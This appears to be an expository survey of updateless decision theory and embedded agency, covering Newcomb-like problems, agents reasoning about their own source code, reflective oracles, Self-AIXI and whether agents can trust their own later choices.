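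The rules are too weak by themselves, because they allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any price change would then be an event the agent had considered impossible, even though its other prices probably imply that changes will happen. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about the results of its policies, including policies for price lists too long for it to have considered directly.

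Demski and colleagues therefore propose further conditions. One is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus the expected value of B. Another, from Soto, is that an agent that believes everything has some property should believe just as strongly that each particular thing has it, even when the sentence about that thing is very long. This would let the agent apply what it knows about consequences to sentences it has not yet assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions is enough for UDT.

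### Agents that have to learn

In puzzles like counterfactual mugging, we specify the agent's beliefs at the start. A real agent has to begin with a broad prior and learn, and a broad prior contains many strange hypotheses. Suppose it gives some weight to a distant world whose inhabitants will richly reward anyone who refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is large enough, an agent that follows UDT refuses to pay Omega. It still refuses after learning that it lives on Earth, because it gives the other world the same weight as before.

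Demski defends UDT against theories on which an agent always updates, but doubts that an agent should keep its first prior forever. One proposal is to have the agent follow UDT from the beliefs it had at some past date, which keeps moving forward but lags behind the present. If Omega came every week to ask for $100 over the same digit of pi, this agent would pay for a while and then stop.

Another proposal treats the choice as a bargain between the two possibilities. Suppose Omega will come five times and you start with $500. Instead of maximizing the average, you maximize the product of what you would end up with in each case:

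| Times you pay | If Omega asks | If Omega rewards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice. Under classic UDT, which maximizes the average, you would pay all five times and might end up with nothing.

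Some critics blame the prior rather than UDT. Agents that update can also take strange hypotheses too seriously, such as that an unseen god will reward them after death for not eating apples. Slepnev pointed out that ordinary UDT already lets an agent learn in simple cases. If a long calculation would show which of two envelopes holds $100 and which leads to a loss of $10,000, the agent does the calculation and opens the one with the $100. Demski agrees about such cases. The trouble comes from hypotheses under which the agent's payoff depends on what it does in situations where the hypothesis is false, as with the distant world. Soto objects that, for any single fact, an agent either lets its action depend on the fact or doesn't. It may be sensible to use some facts and ignore others, but the agent still has to choose for each one.

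Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* takes this criticism further. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning anything, because it can learn a fact and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which facts the agent's actions should depend on. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors may make choices that fit together badly.

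In the game of chicken, each player can be aggressive or yield, and if both are aggressive, both get the worst outcome. A player that will yield to an aggressive opponent invites aggression, so it may prefer to commit to being aggressive before it learns anything about the other. If both players commit early because each believes the other will probably yield, they end up in the conflict that both wanted to avoid.

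A commenter suggested that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but always act on what it has calculated. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse Omega when it knew the relevant digit of pi, but the commenter doubted that such cases are common and thought that an agent could prepare for them, for instance by building another agent. Soto doubted the distinction between observation and calculation, because philosophers since W. V. Quine have questioned whether there is a sharp boundary between facts of logic and facts of observation, and because other agents may not respect the boundary even if there is one. An agent that prepared in advance would also have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose badly.

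## Deciding without knowing one's own program

To choose a policy, an agent needs some idea of what in the world depends on it. In Newcomb's problem this includes the contents of box 2, and in counterfactual mugging it includes Omega's reward. In the first description of UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai's agent uses its own source code to find these things.

Dai's agent has source code S and an input X, which holds all its memories and observations. It treats the universe as a program and looks for every place where that program runs S on X. The output the agent chooses will appear in all those places. Its choice can also affect places that run different code, if that code is logically related to S. For example, another program might give the same output as S for only some inputs, or give only the first bit of S's output.

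Like the proof-based agent, Dai's agent doesn't need anyone to tell it where it is. Suppose the universe is a grid of cells that change by simple rules, and a computer somewhere in the grid runs the agent. The agent doesn't know what a transistor is. But while it tries to prove what the grid would do if S followed some policy, it may locate itself by noticing that one pattern of cells works as an input, another as an output, and S computes the relation between them.

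### Checking the quoted code

Quining gives the agent the text of S but no way to check it. Suppose someone replaces the quoted text with the code of a different program, S′, and leaves the rest of the agent alone. Ideally, the agent would answer "yes, this is my code" before the change and "no" after it. But the part of the agent that answers can read only the quoted text, not its own code. Storing a second copy doesn't help, because someone could have altered that copy too. A program that always answers "yes" would also seem, from the inside, to have passed the test.

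An outside device that gives the agent its own code would solve the problem, just as an operating system can give a program the contents of its own file. The agent would then have to trust the device.

If the buyer of the wine ticket has a false quotation, it may conclude that the program in the seller's file belongs to another customer, pay for the ticket, and get an empty box.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

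An agent that has its correct source code can still count the wrong things as itself. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of agents, showed this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Box 1 holds $1,000, as usual. Whoever the player is, Omega simulates a UDT agent in the player's place and puts $1,000,000 in box 2 if the simulated agent takes only that box.

A UDT agent that plays this game finds its own code inside Omega, so it treats the game as the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent took only one and box 2 is therefore full. If the UDT agent could rewrite itself before the game, it would become an agent that takes both boxes. This is awkward for UDT, because its main attraction is that its followers do what they would have committed to doing.

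Kosoy argues that source code alone is too little information to define who an agent is. Someone who builds a robot knows which body the program runs in, and has no reason to let the program treat something else as itself just because the code matches. Kosoy proposes that the agent consider its origin and choose as if it were deciding what its maker builds.

Let U be the utility, A the agent's code, and P a program that represents the maker and outputs the agent. An ordinary UDT agent picks the policy f with the highest value of

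E(U | A follows f)

and it needs quining to refer to A. Kosoy's simplest alternative replaces A with the output of P:

E(U | P's output follows f)

This agent needs a description of its maker but not of itself. It can still go wrong if Omega simulates an agent that uses this second formula. The player may suspect that P's output is also an agent of this kind, so that its own choice is evidence about the simulated one, and it may take one box again. Kosoy therefore has the agent imagine that its maker built something that doesn't reason at all, a lookup table with an action for every observation:

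E(U | P's output is the lookup table for f)

In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega simulates a UDT agent whether the maker built a one-boxing table or a two-boxing table, so box 2 would be full in both cases. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates whatever the maker built, so box 2 would contain the million only if the maker built a one-boxing table. The agent therefore takes one box.

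A lookup table for every possible observation would be astronomically large, and Kosoy considers several replacements:

| What the agent imagines its maker built | Needs its own code? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table | No | Far too large |
| Any program, which starts after a pause as long as the agent's own search | No | The agent ignores its actual observation during the search |
| Any program that begins with a fixed action for the current observation | No | Fails when payoffs depend on other observations, as in counterfactual mugging |
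| The agent's own program, with such a line added at the start | Yes | Assumes that versions of the agent with different observations will cooperate |

All four require a formal description of the maker, and a human programmer can't write such a description of herself. Kosoy hoped instead to define a generic maker from a specification of the agent's hardware and Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

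### What a maker would want

Omega could also simulate an agent that follows XDT, the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be. Kosoy expects an XDT player to take both boxes and leave with $1,000, and defends this result from the point of view of the player's maker. Omega fills the boxes according to what XDT recommends, no matter what the maker builds. If XDT recommends taking both boxes, box 2 is empty and no other design would earn more.

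One commenter replied that XDT should recommend taking one box, because an XDT agent's decision determines what is in box 2, and $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. Kosoy and the commenter eventually traced their disagreement to what "correct" means. For Kosoy, the correct theory is the one that a rational maker would build into an agent. If XDT recommended one box, a maker would know that box 2 was full and would prefer to build an agent that takes both, so XDT could not be correct by this standard. The commenter compared what XDT's followers get under each recommendation, and they get $999,000 more if it recommends one box. Kosoy's standard makes sense for a maker whose own decision has no connection with Omega's simulation. If the maker also reasons by XDT, the commenter's standard looks better, because the maker can't treat XDT's recommendation as settled while still working it out.

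Kosoy thought random choice could help with evil problems, which penalize any player whose action matches XDT's. XDT can recommend picking an action at random, and no other player will do better. Another commenter objected that Omega, the predictor, could predict the probabilities and penalize players based on them. Kosoy answered that the agent's maker could give it a random password, which all its copies would share and Omega couldn't read. The commenter replied that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor.

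The same commenter worried that agents that go by origin would lose one of the main benefits of quining, the ability to cooperate with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy replied that two agents will still cooperate if their makers are alike, since what one maker builds determines what the other builds. They won't cooperate with a program that has the same code by coincidence, which is right from the maker's point of view, because that program will do the same thing whatever the maker builds.

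A similar idea came up in the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In one example, Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play one Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. People who would defect in this game would want their AIs to defect too, but adding an exception for one game seems like a poor way to design a decision theory. A commenter proposed a rule without exceptions, "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI works out which lookup table its creator would have written with unlimited time, and follows the entry for its current input. Someone replied that people act on their preferences without being able to write them down, so the AI has no formal statement of what its creator would want.

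Dai saw a further difficulty in Kosoy's theories. An agent with more computing power than its maker can simulate the maker and see what the maker built. If the maker did not build a one-boxing table, the agent knows this, and it has no obvious way to work out what would follow if the maker had. Kosoy suggested that the agent should judge each design with only as much computing power as its maker had, and use its extra power to compare more designs. This resembles Demski's proposal to choose a policy with early market prices, and in both proposals the agent has to rely on beliefs that may be poor.

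### How people might find themselves in the world

People can't quine (reproduce their own source code), and some critics doubt that a brain has anything like source code. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists this among the theory's open problems. A UDT agent can treat its connection with another agent as a mathematical question about two programs, but a person doesn't have the programs needed to state that question.

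It isn't clear what kind of uncertainty this is. At present it seems mostly empirical, since no scanner can record all of a living person's neurons at work. Someone with a complete scan would be logically uncertain instead. Even someone who could tell which programs fit their past behavior would be left with many candidates, which would behave differently in situations the person has never faced. Limiting the code's size based on the size of a human head would make the number of candidates finite, and new experiences could then eliminate them one by one. But that limit assumes the person isn't living in a simulation.

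Dai once suggested that a person could count as "me" everything with the same experiences and memories. But two people could share all of these while one of them has a hidden mechanism that makes them defect. A possible repair is to compare lines of reasoning instead of whole people. Before defecting, you would ask whether your reasoning for defecting would also occur to the other player, and whether they would find it convincing. The reasoning then refers to a copy of itself in another mind, much as a quine refers to its own text, and like a quine it depends on an unverified description of itself.

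Nate Soares makes a related distinction in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* between a person, with all their knowledge and memories, and the person's decision algorithm, which is much smaller and runs in many more places. The algorithm may run inside a predictor that doesn't simulate the whole person. A person's choice can therefore affect events that happened before the person existed in full detail. The distinction would make the task easier, since people could look for a small part of themselves, but they would still need to recognize that part when something else runs it.

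Kosoy replied to Dai's list with several possibilities. People may have something like unconscious access to their code, through an intuitive sense of which minds count as "me". It may also be possible to extend Kosoy's later theory of agents so that they can be uncertain about their code. Or people may be better described by a simpler version of the theory, which separates the agent from its environment and in which agents don't need to know their code. Dai still considered most of the problems on the list "wide open".

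Another option is to reason about what kind of person one is. Followers of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave one output or another, which assumes they are certain that they follow that procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". People can suppose this without having seen their code.

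### If I acted differently, I would be a different program

Jessica Taylor applies a similar idea to agents that have read their own code in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). Suppose a robot can take 5 or 10. It reads its source code, which is program A, and takes 10. Later it simulates A, sees that A outputs 10, and considers what would have happened if it had taken 5. A's output is a fixed mathematical fact, so a world in which A outputs 5 contains a contradiction.

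Taylor thinks the robot's question contains a mistake. One program can't have two policies, so if the robot had followed a different policy, its source code would have been different. It would not have read "A" in the first place. This view is called policy-dependent source code.

Suppose program B takes 5 whatever code it reads. The robot can now reason, "If my policy were always to take 5, I would be B, I would have read 'B', and I would have got 5." This involves no contradiction, and 5 is less than 10, so the robot takes 10.

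The robot has to compare whole policies for this to work. A policy of taking 5 after reading "A" and 10 after reading anything else belongs to a third program, C. A robot that runs C reads "C" and takes 10, so it never takes 5. What the robot would have done therefore depends on how it would respond to code it never read. Taylor regards UDT as the natural decision theory for this approach because UDT also compares whole policies.

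The approach would also prevent the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. Those proofs rely on program A taking 5, but an agent that took 10 would not be A, so the proofs give the agent no reason to avoid taking 10. Taylor concludes that such agents don't need the chicken rule.

Taylor previously held that there is no fact about what would have happened. On that view, an agent that hasn't yet worked out its action can still use provable implications to choose, as the proof-based rule does. Once the agent knows which action it took, every implication about the other actions is vacuous. Two agents with different knowledge can therefore disagree about whether an action was good without either being wrong. Policy-dependent source code is supposed to avoid this relativism.

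The drawback is that acting differently would mean a different past. If the robot were B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepts that the differences would go back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events. A commenter proposed a smaller change, a program A′ identical to A except that it takes 5 in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea, but warned that some ways of adding special cases are "stupid" and could lead to bad outcomes in a Troll Bridge problem.

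Demski doubted that the agent could know which code goes with which policy. Working this out takes reasoning, so a good prior isn't enough. If the agent relies on the beliefs it had before reasoning, nothing makes those beliefs accurate. If it does the reasoning, it again faces the problems of spurious proofs, exploration and Troll Bridge. Taylor replied that the agent should use everything it has calculated and be updateless only about what it observes.

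Demski also argued that the worlds where the agent runs different code might be the wrong ones to consider. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and going left has always given a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a world where its program makes it go right despite that experience. Such a world may be very different from the real one, and the reward for going right may be 100 there.

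In Demski's more detailed version, the agent considers a series of "exception-selves". Self N normally goes left, but it goes right if it has had at least N turns and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose one in ten of these selves lives in a world with enormous rewards, and self 10 is one of them. Whenever the real agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, self 10 would go right. Going left would prove that the agent isn't self 10, so it goes right. This happens repeatedly, so the agent never learns to go left more than about 90 percent of the time.

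Taylor answered that the alternative is even stranger, because it is hard to imagine a program that exists to maximize some quantity calculating correctly and going right when left clearly maximizes it. It is much easier to imagine an agent with a different goal, or one that doesn't maximize anything. Taylor expected the approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both connect an agent's policy with what sort of agent it is. The exchange made the idea more plausible to Demski, who still expected it to fail on the exception-selves.

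Demski's objection seems more serious, because removing the contradiction doesn't answer it. Every world the agent considers can be consistent and still be a bad guide to how much utility the agent would get by going right. Taylor acknowledged that the theory was not yet well worked out, and argued only that it had a better chance of success than theories in which the agent reasons about contradictory worlds.

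### Doubting one's own rationality

An agent that knows its own program exactly may still wonder whether the program is a good one. Philosophers debate a version of this question under the name "modesty". *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) defines modesty as the thesis that ideally rational agents can be uncertain of their own rationality.

In one of Carr's examples, Jane gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5. A reliable friend then tells her that someone has almost certainly put a drug in her tea. The drug makes people's probabilities too high or too low for their evidence, and they can't detect this by introspection. In fact nobody drugged Jane, and her 0.5 is perfectly rational, but it still seems that she should be unsure whether it is rational.

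Jane has no reason to think that 0.5 is too high rather than too low, so she has no reason to change it. But this doesn't restore her confidence. If the evidence really supported 0.7, she should have assigned 0.7 before her friend spoke and kept it afterwards. Carr calls this transparent modesty, because Jane knows that her probability is 0.5 and is unsure only whether it is rational.

Philosophers who accept modesty disagree about its effects. "Level-bridgers" hold that doubts about one's rationality can limit which beliefs about the world are rational, while "level-splitters" hold that such doubts, even when rational, are irrelevant to those beliefs. Michael Titelbaum rejects modesty.

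Modesty is hard to reconcile with accuracy-first epistemology, which derives the rules of rationality from the goal of having accurate beliefs. Carr assumes that an ideally rational agent knows this goal and is logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of everything its certainties imply. Such an agent can't be unsure which starting beliefs are rational or how to update them, because both follow from the goal. An agent that isn't logically omniscient could be unsure, because it might not have worked out what follows from the goal.

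Even an omniscient reasoner might be unsure what its evidence is. Carr uses Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with no marks on its face, whose minute hand moves in one-minute steps. Jane can tell the time only to within a minute. If the clock shows 4:21, her evidence is that it shows 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22, and she should give each a probability of 1/3. But if it showed 4:20, her evidence would be that it shows 4:19, 4:20 or 4:21, and her evidence would also be different if it showed 4:22. She should therefore be 2/3 confident that her evidence is different from what it actually is.

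The usual accuracy-first argument rules this out. Before looking at the clock, Jane compares policies that assign beliefs to each body of evidence she might get. Each reading gives her different evidence, so she would always be right if she followed the policy "if my evidence is 4:20 to 4:22, be certain that it is 4:21", with matching rules for the other readings. No policy has higher expected accuracy. On this argument, Jane should be certain of the exact minute, although she can't see it.

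Carr thinks the mistake comes from how the argument builds the believer into the world her beliefs are about. The repair separates the evidence Jane responds to from the evidence "Jane" has in each possible world. Each possibility then pairs a clock reading with a body of evidence. If the possibilities start out equally probable, the policy with the highest expected accuracy gives 1/3 to each of the three readings and leaves Jane unsure what her evidence is. Carr's framework permits this result but doesn't require it, because other assumptions within the framework make Jane certain of her evidence again.

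An agent in Newcomb's problem can't use the same repair to choose between boxes. Carr can leave out the believer's place in the world because the aim is to assess how accurate beliefs are, regardless of their consequences. But the contents of box 2 depend on what the agent or its copy does, so an agent that ignored its own place in the world would miss the connection between its choice and the million.

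## Predicting one's own actions

An agent without access to its source code can still learn what its choices are connected with by predicting its own behavior along with the rest of the world. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis on a list a weight, then moves weight toward those that best predicted what it has seen. If the true hypothesis has a positive weight from the start, the learner's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, even in a world that keeps changing. Game theorists call this requirement on the starting weights a "grain of truth". It is hard to meet when the world contains the learner, because the list then has to describe an agent that uses the same list.

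### Why the list usually leaves the agent out

The best-known ideal learner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a program can generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the first action of the best plan for the whole future. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so the environments it considers don't include a world that contains a second AIXI, and it may never learn to predict such a world.

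*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can't simply add the missing agent. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Player 1 works out its best policy, which isn't on player 2's list, so we add it. This changes player 2's beliefs, and its best policy may now be one that isn't on player 1's list. Adding that policy may then change player 1's best policy. We need lists that already contain the best policies for the agents using them.

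Even unlimited computing power doesn't let two programs predict each other perfectly in the game of Matching Pennies. Each program chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If each program runs the other's code to see what it will choose, neither ever finishes. If both could predict each other perfectly, player 1 would always match and player 2 would always differ, which is impossible.

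### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs, including programs that consult the same device. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a number p. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

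- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed chance of "yes".

Consider a program that asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let x be the chance that the oracle answers "yes", so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer "yes" and x should be 1. If x is above ½, the oracle should always answer "no" and x should be 0. Only x = ½ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

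This value of x is a fixed point, like the prices at which a logical inductor's trading firm has nothing to gain. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that one oracle can follow the rules for all questions at once. They give a simpler proof for finite sets of questions that refer only to each other, by turning the questions into a game. A player who chooses "yes" receives a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1, and a player who chooses "no" receives p. Further players supply the separate oracle answers that the programs need. The game for the contradictory program above has three players. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of possibly random strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium strategies give the oracle's answers.

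An agent can use such an oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (u(1) − u(0) + 1)

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If action 0 has utility 1 and action 1 has utility 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers "no", and the agent takes action 0. The agent doesn't have to simulate anyone to the end, so the world that determines these utilities may contain other agents of the same kind.

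When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Each agent calculates u(0) and u(1) by changing its own output and holding everyone else's fixed, as causal decision theory requires. It therefore defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against an exact copy of itself.

### Changing the oracle's answer

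Jessica Taylor tried to build an updateless agent on the same oracle. The agent's action is the oracle's answer to one question about E. In Taylor's version, E compares an imagined world where the oracle always answers "yes" to that question with one where it always answers "no". A copy of the agent asks the same question, so its action also differs between the two worlds. The agent therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor asks the oracle the same question.

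The attempt fails because the altered oracle is usually no longer reflective. Changing its answer to one question leaves its answers to related questions as they were. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle about the agent's whole program instead of about E. The program returns the oracle's answer about E, so the two answers should change together. In the imagined world, only the answer about E changes, so the agent takes both boxes. For the same reason, the agent defects against a program that always makes the same choice as it does but has slightly different code.

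Taylor considered replacing the whole oracle with another reflective one that gives the desired answer, but such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a program always outputs 1, every reflective oracle answers "yes" when asked whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time. This resembles the difficulty that led to the chicken rule, because the agent has to consider an answer that its own program may rule out. Taylor did not know how to design E so that a suitable oracle always exists.

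### Learning which policy one follows

Taylor's agent has a description of itself but doesn't learn about itself from experience. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that does, called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a list of possible environments, but it also has a list of policies it might be following. It updates the weights on these policies by watching what it does.

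Suppose Self-AIXI considers two policies equally likely to be its own. Under one, it finishes 90 percent of the tasks it starts, and under the other it finishes 30 percent. It therefore expects to finish its next task with probability 0.6. If it finishes, the weight on the 90 percent policy rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and its estimate for the following task also rises to 0.75.

To choose an action a after a history h, Self-AIXI calculates

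Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) × w(ν | h) × Q(h, a; π, ν)

where ω is the weight on a policy π and w is the weight on an environment ν. The last term is the expected future reward if the agent takes a now and follows π afterwards in ν. The agent takes the action with the highest total. AIXI instead assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step.

Suppose starting a task gives a reward of −1 today and finishing it tomorrow gives a reward of 4. AIXI starts because it plans to finish, whereas Self-AIXI starts only if it predicts a high enough chance that it will finish. If that chance is 60 percent, starting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4, so Self-AIXI starts, but if it is 20 percent, starting is worth −0.2, so it doesn't.

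Looking one step ahead can still lead to good long-term plans. As Self-AIXI observes itself repeatedly choosing the better action, it learns to expect good choices later, so its comparison of current actions takes more of the future into account. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

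Catt and colleagues also prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is on its own list. The second is that its predicted behavior doesn't fall much further short of the best plan after an unusual action than after its usual ones. They expected the second assumption to hold except in "exotic" cases.

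The unfinished task suggests how it can fail. An agent that gives itself a 20 percent chance of finishing never starts, so it never learns that if it started, it would find finishing more attractive the next day and do it. Meulemans and colleagues prove the expectation wrong by constructing, for any fixed number of planning steps, an environment that a program can generate and a way of measuring simplicity for which the agent never learns to act optimally. They credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out the failure at about the same time, though without a full proof. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes avoids the problem.

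### Putting the agent on its own list

Catt and colleagues left open how to meet the assumption that Self-AIXI's policy is on its list. Wyeth and co-authors met it in 2025 using reflective oracles, and Meulemans and colleagues describe and extend that work. Earlier researchers had used these oracles to let AIXI-like agents learn about each other.

The list now contains programs that can consult the oracle, and some of them may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns the missing 0.2 to the two outputs in some way, so it gives 1 a definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Any program with access to the oracle can find that probability to any desired precision by checking whether it is above 0.4, then repeating the check at the middle of the remaining range. It can therefore also calculate the weighted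 predictions of all the programs on the list and use them to choose actions. An agent that reasons this way is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it is on the list.

Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about the combined predictions of the whole list, which includes programs that consult this oracle. They prove that consistent answers exist. The two constructions have different drawbacks:

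| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never finish | The oracle fills in their missing outputs arbitrarily | Missing outputs add nothing to the predictions |
| Starting weights | Agents may have different ones | All agents share the same ones |
| Planning | The whole future | A limited number of steps, which may grow over time |

No ordinary computer can run either construction exactly, but both provide a consistent model of agents that predict each other without an endless regress.

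### How an action becomes evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own actions tell it nothing about anyone else. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is a whole *universe*, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent considers an action a, it changes the weight of each universe λ:

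new weight of λ = old weight of λ × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that λ assigns to action a after history h, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of this probability over all universes. The agent then uses the new weights to predict what it will observe. As with policy-dependent source code, an agent that considers a different action is also considering a different world.

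Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two identical agents care only about the current round and see all past moves. Each starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as a separate draw from the same list. Let s be the current probability of a copy and c the chance that an unrelated opponent would cooperate this round. Then:

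- Cooperating is worth 2 × (s + (1 − s) × c).
- Defecting is worth 1 + 2 × (1 − s) × c.

The difference is 2s − 1, so each agent cooperates when it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

Suppose s starts at 25 percent. Half of all policies, by weight, defect in the first round, and half of those defect again after mutual defection. Two copies always make the same move, but two unrelated opponents match only by chance, so each match raises s:

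| Round | Policies that fit the play so far | Probability of a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | Defect |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | Defect |
| 3 | 25% | 57% | Cooperate |

From then on they cooperate in every round, because each further round of matching moves makes it more likely that the other player is a copy. Their early defections gave them the evidence that made cooperation worthwhile.

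Whether the agents cooperate depends on the starting weights. If half of all policies, by weight, would always defect against a defector, the probability of a copy never rises above 40 percent in this example, and the agents never cooperate. In general, cooperation requires a starting probability above m/(1 + m), where m is the weight on policies that always defect against a defector. This threshold is one third when m is one half.

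### What the agents converge to

Meulemans and colleagues prove a general theorem about repeated games in which everyone sees every move. If each agent's list contains a grain of truth and no action ever has probability zero, the agents come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and its beliefs about how the game will go are nearly correct. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium, but so can mutual defection, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will learn to cooperate.

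A subjective embedded equilibrium also doesn't require correct beliefs about actions the agents don't take. When agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, the concept rules out almost nothing, because any set of policies without randomness is such an equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behavior would bring disaster, and so never change and never discover its mistake. Garrabrant's example of the rich trader who keeps an agent from taking 10 has the same structure. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that their agents need some form of deliberate exploration.

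In this wider setting, an agent that separates itself from the world can behave exactly the same way if it has the hypothesis that the other player copies its moves. It will cooperate because it thinks cooperating *causes* the other to cooperate, which is false but never contradicted by what it sees. Meulemans and colleagues reply that it is easier to justify believing the two agents are identical. Describing two identical agents takes about half as much code as describing two different ones of similar complexity, so a prior that favors short programs should favor identical agents.

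A theorem supports this by showing that any such prior links some policies to some environments as strongly as one likes. That is a good reason not to treat oneself as unrelated to everything else. But the theorem doesn't give the probability of facing a copy of oneself in any particular game. That probability also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, so the choice of language may determine whether two agents cooperate.

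The agents also update on everything they observe. They follow a sequential form of evidential decision theory, so they would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once they saw that the coin had landed the wrong way. Meulemans and colleagues set aside functional decision theory and rules that evaluate whole policies because they consider both hard to formalize for agents that act repeatedly.

### Trusting choices that one can't foresee

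An agent that can predict itself only roughly may want to fix its later choices in advance. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would have no reason to do so. They say that an agent *trusts* a later choice if it would not prefer to fix that choice in advance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later choices, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

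An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. The proof is short. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behavior without the rewriting and is therefore just as good. Demski and colleagues want a result that respects what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a later choice without predicting what it will be. This proof does not address that problem, because the agent makes all its decisions in a single step and has no later choice to trust.

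They therefore turn to Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. An agent using this version can fail to coordinate its responses, as in the earlier offer of $10 or $20, where its answers to heads and tails have to match. If the agent expects to say "$10" on tails, it settles for $10 on heads. It would gain by fixing its answer to tails as "$20", so the theorem has to exclude problems like this.

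The main theorem concerns an action m that also forces the agent's response to one other observation. Let m′ be an action that looks the same from outside but forces nothing. The proof has five steps:

1. By a fairness assumption, m is worth the same as taking m′ and then giving the same response freely.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair, made up of a first action that forces nothing and a later response.
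3. The agent expects at least as much from the best first action followed by "whatever response belongs to the best pair", even if it doesn't know which response that is.
4. By a coordination assumption, the agent is certain that this is also the response that looks best on its own.
5. The agent knows its decision rule, so it is certain that it will give the response that looks best on its own. It can therefore expect this much from the first action without forcing anything.

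So m is worth no more than the best action that does not affect the later choice. The agent has used its knowledge of the rule but has not predicted what the rule will select.

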